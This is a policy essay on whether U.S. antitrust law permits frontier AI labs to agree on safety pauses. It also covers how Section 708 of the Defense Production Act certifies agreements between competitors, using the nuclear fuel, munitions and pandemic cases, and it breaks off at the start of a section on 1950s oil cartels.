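# National Security Agencies as Certifiers of AI Safety Agreements

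## Why AI companies want permission to make safety agreements, and what a certifier does

In the United States, antitrust law restricts agreements between competing companies on prices, output and release dates. Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, would like to make some agreements of this sort for safety. Under these safety agreements, they would warn one another of dangers, apply common safeguards or, most ambitiously, hold back a dangerous model together. A safety agreement to hold back the training or release of a model is called a pause agreement. The government could protect a safety agreement by certifying it. The certifier is the official or agency that examines the agreement in advance and approves it in writing, and the companies can then rely on the approval if someone sues them. The agencies that enforce antitrust law are the obvious candidates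 for this role. A defense or intelligence agency is a less obvious one, attractive mainly because its staff can see secret evidence of what an AI model can do.

### How antitrust law treats a pause agreement

Section 1 of the federal Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would cover almost any business contract, so the Supreme Court has long applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Courts judge most agreements by the rule of reason. The plaintiff shows that the agreement harms competition in some market, the defendants show how it helps competition, and the court asks whether they could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way. A few kinds of agreement, including price fixing, bid rigging and limits on output, are illegal per se, which means that the plaintiff has to prove that the defendants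 made the agreement, and the defendants get no chance to justify it.

A pause agreement could fall on either side of that line. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed one design in 2023. Laboratories test their models for dangerous capabilities, and when a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the other laboratories, which stop work on similar models. The laboratories then investigate the danger, build defenses, and resume work once the models meet safety thresholds. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) analyzes this scheme under Section 1 and finds that the legal risk grows with the strength of the commitment. Section 1 requires an agreement, and there is none if each laboratory decides for itself whether to stop. If the laboratories sign a contract to stop, a court could see rivals cutting supply and find the deal illegal per se. A middle version,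 in which each laboratory contracts separately with one auditor who runs the tests and triggers the pauses, is easier to defend, though one company's failed test still takes another company's product off the market. The terms that would make a pause work (firm commitments, notice, verification, and a penalty for cheating) are also the best evidence that an agreement exists.

A court might not apply the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law". But it used the rule of reason to judge the limits on televised college football in that case, because teams cannot offer a league at all without some common rules. It still struck the limits down. AI companies could try a similar argument, but a court that accepted it could still strike down their agreement.

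Under antitrust law, companies may defend an agreement by arguing that it improves competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous, which is close to what a pause agreement presupposes. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient with AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company's general counsel has to advise before any court rules, and the company risks years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general, who are not bound by any federal promise of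 leniency. That risk probably affects companies' behavior more than the doctrine does.

### Why threat data is easier to share than a timetable

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, faced a milder form of this problem in 2014. Companies hesitated to warn competitors of cyberattacks because their lawyers had told them that sharing information with a rival was risky. In a joint policy statement, the agencies said that antitrust law was not a roadblock to legitimate sharing of this kind. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, they could take this position because attack signatures and defensive measures are technical data that reveal little about a rival's prices, output, customers, costs or plans. A laboratory that learns how criminals tricked a competitor's model still has as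 much reason to release a better one. An agreement on pace is different because it settles who releases the next model and when, which is what the laboratories compete over.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which sharing such data for cybersecurity purposes does not violate antitrust law. That mattered because the agencies' statement covered only their own intentions, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

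Some AI safety work sits between these two cases, such as efforts to counter distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. American laboratories accuse Chinese ones of doing this on an industrial scale. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, testified that antitrust concerns made members cautious even about discussing how to spot distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* relays this testimony. Its writers helped to shape a bill on the subject, so they have an interest in making the barrier look high, though they concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. Their argument is stronger for joint action than for discussion. If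 several laboratories agreed to release new models only to trusted partners at first, so that nobody could copy them, the agreement would resemble a limit on output.

The existing tools for reassuring companies do not go that far. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reviews them. The antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating its view of a specific plan, but the answer often takes months and does not bind private plaintiffs. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act has courts judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output. A joint testing program might fit under that statute, but a pause agreement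 almost certainly would not.

### The request for a waiver in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation by 2024, as Felstead noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). On September 12, 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was improving faster than companies could learn to control it. He proposed three steps, in which each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Some of the coordination between companies, he wrote, was "legally challenging" and would need government support. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of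 the idea within hours, according to Miller (2026) in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

The scope of Amodei's request is less clear than the reaction suggests. The Indian Express quotes him as seeking "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which would be far smaller than a waiver for joint limits on progress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, however, describes AI companies approaching Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

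OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Consumers soon cited such public statements as evidence in a class action (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Antitrust officials were mostly unreceptive. In remarks on September 15 that he presented as personal opinion, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption are asking for barriers that will protect them from challengers: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Stanley Woodward, who was then running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, pointed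 to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and promised a meeting to any laboratory with a concrete concern. Two former enforcers objected. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, argued that existing laws cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said that companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products", and that legitimate security collaboration needs no exemption because it is already legal.

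Gail Slater, who headed the Antitrust Division before Woodward, saw no exemption for AI companies on national security grounds, according to MLex's *US DOJ's Slater sees no antitrust exemption for AI firms*. She stepped down in February 2026, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), so her refusal predates Amodei's essay, but it shows how enforcers received the argument that a security certifier would depend on.

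Competitors and critics suspected that the request was self-interested. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, wrote that a small group of commercially aligned companies should not set the rules under an antitrust waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) treated the request as a ruse.

In much of this exchange, the participants were discussing different kinds of cooperation. Lehane, Woodward and Kanter have a good case for cooperation that resembles sharing threat data, but none of them claimed that rivals may lawfully sign a binding pause agreement. Kanter also argued that each company can make its own products safe without its rivals, which does bear on a pause. Felstead quotes Anthropic's reply that a company that stops alone only changes who is in front. Whether that is true depends on the particular danger, so someone has to judge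 it case by case.

The debate had moved only a little by early December. On November 17, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance from the agencies would help. The agencies do not seem to have issued any. On November 30, Amodei proposed binding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants regulators to have the power to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk, and a qualified agency to set the thresholds. Such a law would remove most of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute are not conspiring. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks on its own, the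 only form of pause that Section 1 does not restrict. On December 3, the White House met the signatories of its voluntary AI accord, but the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) concern each company's own auditors and controls and do not protect agreements between companies from antitrust law.

### The four questions before a certifier

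Certification differs from all of these because a certifier approves one particular agreement, and the approval protects only those who keep to it. Guidance describes in general terms what enforcers will tolerate, and a statutory exemption protects a whole class of conduct. Depending on the statute, certification may provide full immunity from suit or an antitrust defense, which lets a company that has been sued win if it proves that it did what the certifier approved.

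Suppose three laboratories ask for approval to hold back, for 90 days, any model that can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Their request raises four questions.

The certifier must decide whether the danger is real. To do that, it needs a capability finding, a test result showing that a model can do the dangerous thing, and has to judge whether the test was sound. A laboratory that has fallen behind has a motive to exaggerate the danger, since a pause would give it time to catch up.

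The certifier has to decide whether the agreement is needed, which means choosing between Kanter's view and Anthropic's based on the facts. There is no case for stopping together if the laboratory that found the problem can fix it in a week, or if the laboratories could share the test and the remedy instead.

The certifier would ask whether the agreement harms competition more than necessary, and Gomez's complaint belongs under this question. The certifier would look at how long the pause lasts, which models it covers, what the companies learn about one another's plans, and how the agreement treats those left out of the negotiations. A 90-day pause on one kind of model would harm competition less than a freeze on all training.

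A certifier would have to check whether the companies are keeping to the agreement. They could break it by training in secret, or stretch it, for instance by using safety meetings to talk about prices. Anthropic's conditions for a credible pause include a statement of what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, so a certifier's work would continue well after the companies sign.

Together, these questions require weighing a gain in safety against a loss of competition. The Supreme Court refused to let the engineers ask a court to do this, and one of the Chamber's experts thought such balancing was also "beyond the remit and expertise" of the antitrust agencies. So a certifier needs a statute that tells it to do the weighing, and Congress has to choose whose judgment to trust.

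### Classified evidence

Some capability findings are classified information, which the government restricts by law or executive order. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, set three levels according to the harm that disclosure could reasonably do to national security: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, an official decision after a background investigation that he or she can be trusted at that level. The person must also need the information for work, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret file. The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, and it forbids officials to classify anything to restrain competition. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records,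 but its first exemption allows an agency to withhold properly classified ones. A requester can challenge the withholding in court, where judges may read the documents in private but usually defer to the agency.

Much of the evidence about AI models is therefore not classified. If a company finds through its own tests that its model can write attack software, that finding is ordinarily a trade secret, which the company may share with anyone. Classification applies when government experts do the testing or supply secret knowledge that the test requires. Nuclear weapons are the main exception, because federal law restricts information about their design from the moment someone produces it.

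### The case for a security agency, and what tells against it

Defense and intelligence agencies have an advantage in assessing secret findings. Their staff hold clearances, know what attackers can already do without AI, and can judge whether a model would let attackers do more. These agencies may also know more than anyone else about foreign laboratories, which matters in deciding whether a pause is wise. Meserole put the American lead at four to six months, so a 90-day pause could use up half of it or more. An antitrust lawyer at the FTC has no independent way to check either point. But a security agency could contribute what it knows without having the power to approve agreements, by briefing a certifier elsewhere in government whose staff hold clearances.

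None of the participants in the 2026 debate explicitly proposed that a defense or intelligence agency should certify safety agreements. Felstead looks to Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC. The bill supported in Just Security would have companies notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. Amodei refers to the government in general, and later to a qualified agency. The closest think tank paper, the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security*, studies how courts should treat security when they impose remedies on AI companies. It proposes no certifier and disclaims any wish to let security override economic concerns. The idea comes from existing law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already allows defense officials, among others, to sponsor agreements between competitors, and the government has used defense and security institutions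 in similar roles before.

That history can test objections about secrecy and competence. If the finding behind an agreement is classified, the companies that benefit may know the reasons for it while the rivals, customers and courts affected by it do not. The history can show whether anyone outside the agency ever managed to check approvals of this kind, and how long that took. The Defense Department, also called the Department of War since September 2025, employs people who know weapons and contractors, but they may not be good judges of competition between companies. The history can also show how good its officials' judgment was when they gave their views on the subject.

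The last is about motive. A security agency buys AI models for its own use. It might approve a pause that keeps a capability from the public while the military continues to use it, or reject a sensible pause because it fears China, and justify either decision on safety grounds. The question in each case is whether officials with a military interest in an industry kept that interest separate from the judgment the law required of them.

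## The Defense Production Act's approval procedure, as used for nuclear fuel and munitions

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act divides the certifier's job between two officials. The sponsor, usually the head of a department that needs something from the industry, certifies that the agreement is necessary for national defense. The Attorney General must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would serve the same purpose. The companies get no legal protection for carrying out the agreement unless both officials approve it in writing, so a defense official cannot clear an agreement between competitors alone.

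Congress passed the Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Its better-known powers are compulsory, such as the power to make a company perform government contracts. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in their dispute over safety limits. Section 708 covers voluntary cooperation by companies, which make an agreement and carry it out through documented methods called plans of action. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020), "national defense" in the Act includes preparing for and recovering from national emergencies such as a pandemic.

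Two departments have begun using Section 708 since 2025. The Energy Department has completed the approval procedure for an agreement on nuclear fuel. The Pentagon gained the power in June 2026 to sponsor agreements between munitions makers and is still early in the procedure.

### The President's finding

The President must first find that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to ..." or to the programs that prepare for it, according to the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The word "may" sets a low bar. Section 708 does not list the evidence he must weigh, and nobody has to confirm his finding.

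Congress also broadened the allowed purpose of these agreements in 2009. Until then, they had to help defend the country by developing preparedness programs and expanding production beyond essential civilian demand, which an agreement to withhold a product could hardly have done. Now they only have to "help provide for the national defense".

For nuclear fuel, President Trump signed Executive Order 14302 on May 23, 2025, directing the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with domestic nuclear companies. Officials later wrote in the Department of Energy's *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025) that the President had "effectively made such a finding" by signing it. They cited the country's heavy dependence on foreign uranium, Russia's monopoly on commercial production of fuel for next-generation reactors, and the race to dominate AI, which requires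 electricity for data centers. The dependence is well documented, but the word "effectively" shows how loosely a department can treat the finding.

### Who may sponsor an agreement, and whose permission they need

The President can delegate his authority only to officials confirmed by the Senate, which excludes unconfirmed White House advisers. A 2012 executive order had already given the authority to the Energy Secretary. Theodore Garrish, the Assistant Secretary for Nuclear Energy, signs the meeting notices and receives the Justice Department's letters.

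A sponsor must consult the Attorney General and the FTC at least ten days before it consults anyone in the industry, and it needs the Attorney General's approval to begin. The FTC's role is advisory throughout, so Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman who called the AI companies' request "moat-digging", could object to an agreement under Section 708 but not block it.

The Energy Department's rule, *Implementing Voluntary Agreements Under the Defense Production Act* (2025), now in the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what the sponsor's proposal to the Attorney General must include at this stage: the agreement's purpose, the facts behind the threat finding, the proposed participants and any coordination with other agencies. The Justice Department's published notices do not give the date when it permitted the approach to the nuclear companies, so an outsider cannot check the ten-day interval.

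The procedure can be shortened only if an event has degraded or destroyed critical infrastructure and the President personally determines that an agreement is necessary to meet the resulting defense needs. The sponsor may then skip the ten-day consultation, and the government publishes its rule and notices as soon as practicable, but the agreement still needs both approvals.

Sponsors also need procedural rules, which the Attorney General must approve and which cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has had such rules since 1981, and the Defense Department concurred in them. The Energy Department wrote its own and published them on August 25, 2025 as an interim final rule, meaning that it invited comments only after settling the text. It justified this by finding "urgent and compelling circumstances". The 30-day comment period ran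 at the same time as the 30-day delay, so the rule took effect on September 24. Taking comments late probably did little harm, since the rule follows the statute closely. The rule also overrides any conflicting term in an agreement, so the companies cannot contract out of the safeguards.

### Public meetings and a draft

Companies and officials develop the agreement at meetings that the sponsor chairs. The Attorney General and the FTC chairman, or their delegates, must take part. The sponsor announces each meeting in the Federal Register at least seven days ahead. Any interested person may submit written views, and may attend unless the sponsor closes the meeting. The sponsor sends a verbatim transcript to the Attorney General and the FTC.

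The Energy Department first briefed companies in an online session on September 5, before the rule took effect. *DPA708 Info Session for U.S. Nuclear Companies* (Department of Energy, 2025) gives the agenda, which included a reminder about private contacts with officials. On October 15, the department published a notice citing the new rule and announcing a public meeting (Department of Energy, 2025). The meeting took place on October 23 at the offices of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and people could also follow it online.

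On November 17 the department published a draft agreement. Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025), a law firm's alert, describes it as a framework that gives antitrust protection to actions taken under approved plans of action. The public had until November 24 to comment. Section 708 sets no minimum comment period for a draft agreement, but a week gives customers and small competitors very little time to work out what a whole industry might do under the agreement.

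Any U.S. company in the nuclear fuel cycle could ask to join, wherever its ultimate owner was based, and so could users of the fuel. Membership is free, but the Department of Energy's Office of Nuclear Energy must approve each member, according to the department's project page. Section 708 requires the participants to be "reasonably representative" of their industry. The sponsor therefore has a good deal of influence over who gets the protection, and a complaint like that of Aidan Gomez, the head of a smaller AI company, would apply to that influence. In this case membership seems to have been broad. Advisor Perspectives' *The Consortium Fueling the Nuclear Renaissance*, an article for investors, describes members ranging from miners and enrichers to component suppliers, construction firms, reactor developers and utilities.

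### Double approval in December 2025 and April 2026

Subsection (f) requires two approvals for each agreement. The sponsor must approve the agreement, certify in writing that it is necessary for the purposes of Section 708, and submit a copy to Congress. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC chairman, must find in writing that the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by a less anticompetitive agreement, or without any agreement, and must publish the finding. Each plan of action needs the same two approvals. The Attorney General has delegated his part to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division.

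Gail Slater, who then held that post, made the finding for the nuclear fuel agreement on December 12, 2025, eighteen days after the comment period closed. Her finding is compatible with her view that AI companies had no such exemption, because the nuclear fuel agreement had a statute the Antitrust Division could apply, Section 708, and a sponsor to certify the defense need, while the AI companies had neither.

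The published version, the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2025), appeared on December 19. It describes the procedure, lists the parts of the industry that the agreement covers, and reports that the division reviewed the proposal and consulted the FTC. Its finding repeats the test in subsection (f) almost word for word. It does not explain which alternatives the division considered, which markets it thought at risk, or why a narrower agreement would have failed. The notice also quotes the wording for a plan of action, although the document under review was a voluntary agreement, and gets the title of the executive order wrong. The division may have done careful work in private, but readers cannot tell that from the notice.

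The Energy Department soon revised the agreement. On April 17, 2026, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, made two more findings. One covered the revised agreement and appeared in the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2026). The other covered the plans of action and appeared beside it in the Federal Register (2026) on April 23. Neither finding includes reasons. The sponsor must be a Senate-confirmed official, but an acting official can give the second approval. This is odd because the second approval exists to check the first.

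The process took eleven months from the President's order to approved plans of action, even without a reported lawsuit or a dispute between the two departments.

### What the companies may do together

Companies mine and mill uranium ore, convert it to a gas, enrich it to raise the share of the isotope that splits easily, and fabricate it into reactor fuel. They may also recycle part of the used fuel. Each stage has few suppliers, and the government wants all the stages to expand at the same time, because an enricher will not build new capacity without a converter to supply it and a utility to buy from it. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to plan together.

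The revised agreement has three committees. Material Sufficiency covers mining and milling, conversion and enrichment. Market-Integrated Fuel Utilization covers fabrication, recycling and reactors. Human Mobilization covers the workforce, the supply chain, and economics and finance. The executive order also gave priority to companies that had reached milestones in the "cooperative procurement" (joint buying) of enriched uranium. Joint buying can help suppliers invest, but buyers can also use it to force prices down, and a committee that covers finance could easily end up discussing prices. The notices list the committees and their subjects but not which discussions are off limits.

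The 2020 pandemic agreement reached further into the market. On March 27, President Trump delegated the authority to the Secretaries of Health and Human Services and of Homeland Security. FEMA, which is part of Homeland Security and already had procedural rules, published a draft agreement 53 days later, on May 19. The Energy Department had taken almost six months to reach the same point. FEMA's draft provided for a committee of companies and officials, chaired by a senior FEMA executive. The companies could share information about supply bottlenecks and future demand, and cooperate in manufacturing, allocating and distributing medical supplies.

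When companies jointly decide which customers get scarce goods, they come close to dividing a market, which is normally illegal per se. To keep tight control, FEMA limited the antitrust defense in its draft agreement to actions that the chair or another designated FEMA official had overseen and approved, the Congressional Research Service reported. The defense did not cover anything a company did before it joined or after it left. The pandemic agreement shows that the procedure can allow cooperation on sensitive matters if an official is present and answers for each step. Like the nuclear agreement, it aimed to increase production and delivery.

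### Monitoring, expiry and termination

After approval, the Attorney General and the FTC chairman must monitor whether the agreement serves its purpose and follows the rules, whether the companies keep to its terms, and whether the agreement damages competition. When the Department of Justice announced the April approvals, it promised to lead this work with the FTC and the Energy Department. Both the Attorney General and the sponsor must report to Congress and the President at least once a year.

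Supervision of meetings is looser after approval than before. Antitrust officials must be present while an agreement is being developed. Once it is in force, they may attend, but the government can instead be represented by any federal employee, including one from the sponsoring department. Records kept by the companies also replace the verbatim transcript. Under the Energy Department's rule, the companies must keep these records, including their messages to one another about the agreement, for five years and let the antitrust agencies inspect them on request. One company can also meet alone with department officials to pass on information if the antitrust agencies promptly receive a copy.

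An agreement lapses after five years unless both approving officials renew their findings. The limit was two years until 2009. Either official can modify or terminate it in writing at any time, after consulting the other and the FTC. The companies immediately lose protection for future actions but keep it for what they have already done. A company can also leave the nuclear agreement by giving written notice.

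The Attorney General can therefore stop a sponsor at four points: when approving its rules, when it asks to approach the industry, when the agreement is ready, and at any time after that. These powers are formally a strong check on a department that has grown too close to its suppliers, but their effect depends on how willing the Attorney General is to oppose a cabinet colleague who has invoked national defense.

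### The Pentagon and the munitions makers

The munitions case will test that, since its sponsor is the Pentagon. President Trump's brief determination of June 11, 2026, published in the Federal Register (2026), makes an explicit finding in the words of Section 708, citing limited production capacity, fragile supply chains and long waits for components. It delegates to the Secretary of War the authority to make voluntary agreements and set up advisory committees, but it does not shorten the procedure, which still requires the usual consultation with the antitrust agencies and the Attorney General's approval.

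The background was the war against Iran. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* cites an April analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that the United States might have used more than half of its stock of four critical munitions. Three days after the President signed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now held the delegated authority, said in a television interview that talk of a stockpile crisis was "a manufactured story". Both could be right, since Hegseth was talking about stocks and the President about factories. Still, the official who would have to certify an agreement as necessary was playing down the emergency that had prompted it.

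Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, had been working toward a voluntary agreement since about September 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act*, he says he wants to present supply problems to the companies and let them "communicate and work together, essentially collude". For example, ten to twelve companies want to make solid rocket motors, which propel many missiles, and he would like to gather them in one room and ask how the Pentagon should approach that market. The discussions could also cover engineering, the workforce, materials and certification.

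Cadenazzi said that such conversations could not happen without the government's framework. That is too strong for much of his list, since competitors can lawfully discuss many technical problems. But his claim holds for the question about the market, because a dozen would-be suppliers jointly advising their main customer on how to buy can easily end up deciding who gets the work.

The Pentagon would have mixed interests in the agreement. It buys the motors, and it was investing $1 billion in the rocket motor business of one manufacturer, L3Harris. As sponsor, it would also certify that the agreement was necessary. It has reason to oppose collusion, which would raise the prices it pays. But a buyer short of missiles may care more about speed, and an investor may not mind collusion if its own company does well. These ordinary temptations are the reason for having a second approval from someone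 who buys no rocket motors.

The Pentagon does not appear to have concluded any agreement by October 2026. A law firm's primer published on Mondaq that month describes what the nuclear companies may do under their agreement, but for munitions it describes only the determination and the steps that would follow. The determination alone does not protect companies, and the primer advises them not to coordinate until the government has approved an agreement that covers them.

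### What may stay secret

Section 708 starts from openness and then allows exceptions. They differ for meetings and for documents.

| What | Rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings to develop an agreement | Open, with seven days' notice | Sponsor may close them on any Sunshine Act ground; the notice is still due |
| Meetings to carry out an agreement | Open, with advance notice | Same grounds; if closed, the notice may follow within ten days |
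| Transcripts and the agreement itself | Open to inspection and copying | FOIA exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Company records that officials obtain | Open to inspection and copying | FOIA exemptions 1, 3 and 4 |
| Attorney General's finding | Published in the Federal Register | None |
| Copy of the agreement for Congress | Sponsor must submit it | None |

The Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976 lists ten grounds for closing an agency's meetings, including classified information, trade secrets, personal privacy, and the risk that early disclosure would frustrate something the agency plans to do. These give a sponsor many possible reasons to close a meeting, but its grounds for withholding documents are narrower. It can use only three exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which are exemption 1 for classified information, exemption 3 for information that another statute keeps secret,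 and exemption 4 for trade secrets and confidential business information. A sponsor cannot withhold a transcript on the ground that it records frank internal debate, a common reason for agencies to refuse other requests.

Until 1991 a sponsor could close a meeting or withhold a record only if the information was classified or another statute protected it. Congress then allowed sponsors to withhold business secrets as well, and to close meetings on any ground listed in the Sunshine Act. It also exempted activity under approved agreements from the federal law on advisory committees.

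The Department of Energy's *Notice of Closed Meetings to Implement Voluntary Agreements* (2026) lists the nuclear fuel sessions of March 2026, which covered seven subjects from mining to utilities, and a steering committee meeting. The department closed all of them because the discussion was likely to reveal trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It did not invoke classification. The secrecy partly protects competition, since an open meeting would let other rivals hear the companies' plans. But it also keeps out the customers who would be the first to notice if the companies were discussing prices.

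The department announced these meetings late. If it closes a meeting, it has ten days to publish a notice. The notice for March was scheduled to appear on April 9, and of the 26 sessions it lists with dates, only the three on March 31 fell within the limit. The notices before and after it were also late. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes federal notices, the January meetings were announced on February 24 (*DOE's Clandestine Nuke Fuel Huddles Fuel Defense Act Plans*, 2026), and meetings mostly held in April were announced on May 18 (*Energy Department Holds Closed Nuclear Supply Meetings*, 2026). FEMA was more punctual under the pandemic agreement. On October 8, it announced two meetings that it had held on September 30 and October 7 (FEMA, 2021). Late notices are a minor fault, but if a civilian department misses the deadline three times over uranium, there is little reason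 to expect a more secretive agency to be more punctual.

The public would learn little about a classified agreement. The sponsor could withhold the text under FOIA exemption 1 and close every meeting. The public would see notices that meetings had taken place and the Attorney General's finding, which would contain no reasons if it followed the nuclear model. The sponsor does not have to publish its own certification until the agreement comes up for renewal. Congress would still receive a copy of the agreement, and would be the only body outside the executive branch certain to see the terms.

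Under subsection (m), anyone who thinks the government is hiding too much can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can order the release of records and block the closing of a meeting. The judge decides afresh instead of deferring to the department and may read the documents in private, and the government must justify the secrecy. This is a safeguard against unjustified claims of commercial secrecy, which a judge can assess as well as an official can. It is probably weaker for classified information, because judges in FOIA cases usually defer to the government there despite a similar instruction to decide afresh. A suit also comes too late to open a meeting that the public learns of only afterwards, though it could still obtain the records. Subsection (m) covers only secrecy, so it does not let the court decide whether the Attorney General was right to approve the agreement.

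### How the antitrust defense works

If a utility outside the nuclear agreement sued two enrichment companies for fixing prices, the agreement would not keep the case out of court, and subsection (j) would place the burden of proving the antitrust defense on the companies.

Companies claiming the defense must show that the President or his delegate initiated the agreement, that both officials approved it, and that the companies took the disputed action to carry it out. The agreement or a plan of action must have specified that action or at least covered it. The companies must also show that they complied with Section 708, its regulations, and the agreement's terms. The defense is available only if the President's delegate "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement, which is partly outside the companies' control. If the sponsor approves an agreement and then neglects it, the companies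 may discover years later that they had no protection.

The late meeting notices raise a similar doubt. The Energy Department is responsible for publishing them, so a company could argue that it met all of its own obligations under the rules. A plaintiff could reply that the procedure as a whole was defective and that supervision was lax. The companies would probably have the stronger argument, but no court has settled the question.

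The utility could still win if it showed that the companies had acted "for the purpose of violating the antitrust laws". Subsection (j)(4) puts the burden of proving this purpose on the plaintiff, although the Congressional Research Service lists its absence among the things that companies must prove. Between 1975 and 1991 companies had to prove their own good faith, but Congress removed the requirement because a House committee thought it vague and unreasonably difficult to meet. Toto, Sigillito and Gidley (2020), in *A Novel Antitrust Defense for COVID-19 Agreements*, suggest that the exception may cover only actions taken solely to break the law and outside the approved agreement. They are defense lawyers writing for clients, and the word "solely" is not in the statute.

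The protection also applies to both civil and criminal cases under state and federal antitrust law, so it covers cases brought by state attorneys general, which a federal promise of leniency cannot. Companies are protected while they develop an agreement, before the final approvals, provided that the government initiated the process and they followed the rules. They cannot start the process themselves, so three laboratories that wanted a safety agreement would first have to persuade an official to sponsor one.

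The defense also has a gap. Subsection (j) mentions only antitrust laws and "any similar law of any State", but plaintiffs often add claims under state consumer protection laws to an antitrust suit. Toto and colleagues argue that the defense should defeat these claims because they are substitutes for antitrust claims, and the statute would otherwise fail its purpose in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service was doubtful, because Section 708 defines the antitrust laws to include the FTC's rules on unfair competition but not those on deceptive practices. The text supports the Research Service's reading, and the Service suggested that Congress could amend the law. Congress provided a separate defense for breach of contract. Under subsection (o), a company can use this defense if action under an approved agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach, though the company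 must still limit the other side's losses.

Energy officials called this protection "immunity" when they introduced their rule, and the word appears once in the statute's termination provision. The Justice Department's April 2026 phrase, a "limited antitrust defense", is more accurate. Immunity would normally end a case near its start, whereas a defense may require the company to hand over documents, produce witnesses and persuade a judge or jury that it stayed within the terms. If those terms were classified, the company might have to rely on evidence it could not show in open court.

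There are no published decisions on the protection that Section 708 gives, so it is unknown how courts would treat any of this. According to the primer on Mondaq, there are also no reports of an Attorney General rejecting a proposed agreement. The primer attributes this to cooperation, because sponsors and antitrust officials can settle problems before the formal approval. That is plausible, especially since antitrust officials attend the drafting meetings. But the record would look the same if Attorneys General simply gave way to sponsors, and without reasons in the findings, no one outside the government can tell which explanation is right.

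## Oil companies and the National Security Council, 1950 to 1975

Unlike the published record of Section 708, the oil disputes of the 1950s show what can happen when antitrust lawyers and security officials disagree. In 1952 the Justice Department was investigating the world's largest oil companies for criminal conspiracy, and the State and Defense Departments wanted it to stop. The dispute went to the National Security Council, where the President meets the heads of those departments. Within two years the government had dropped the criminal investigation, and the Attorney General had told five American companies that they could lawfully share Iran's oil, while his own department was suing them over their other arrangements abroad.

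### The petroleum agreement of 1951

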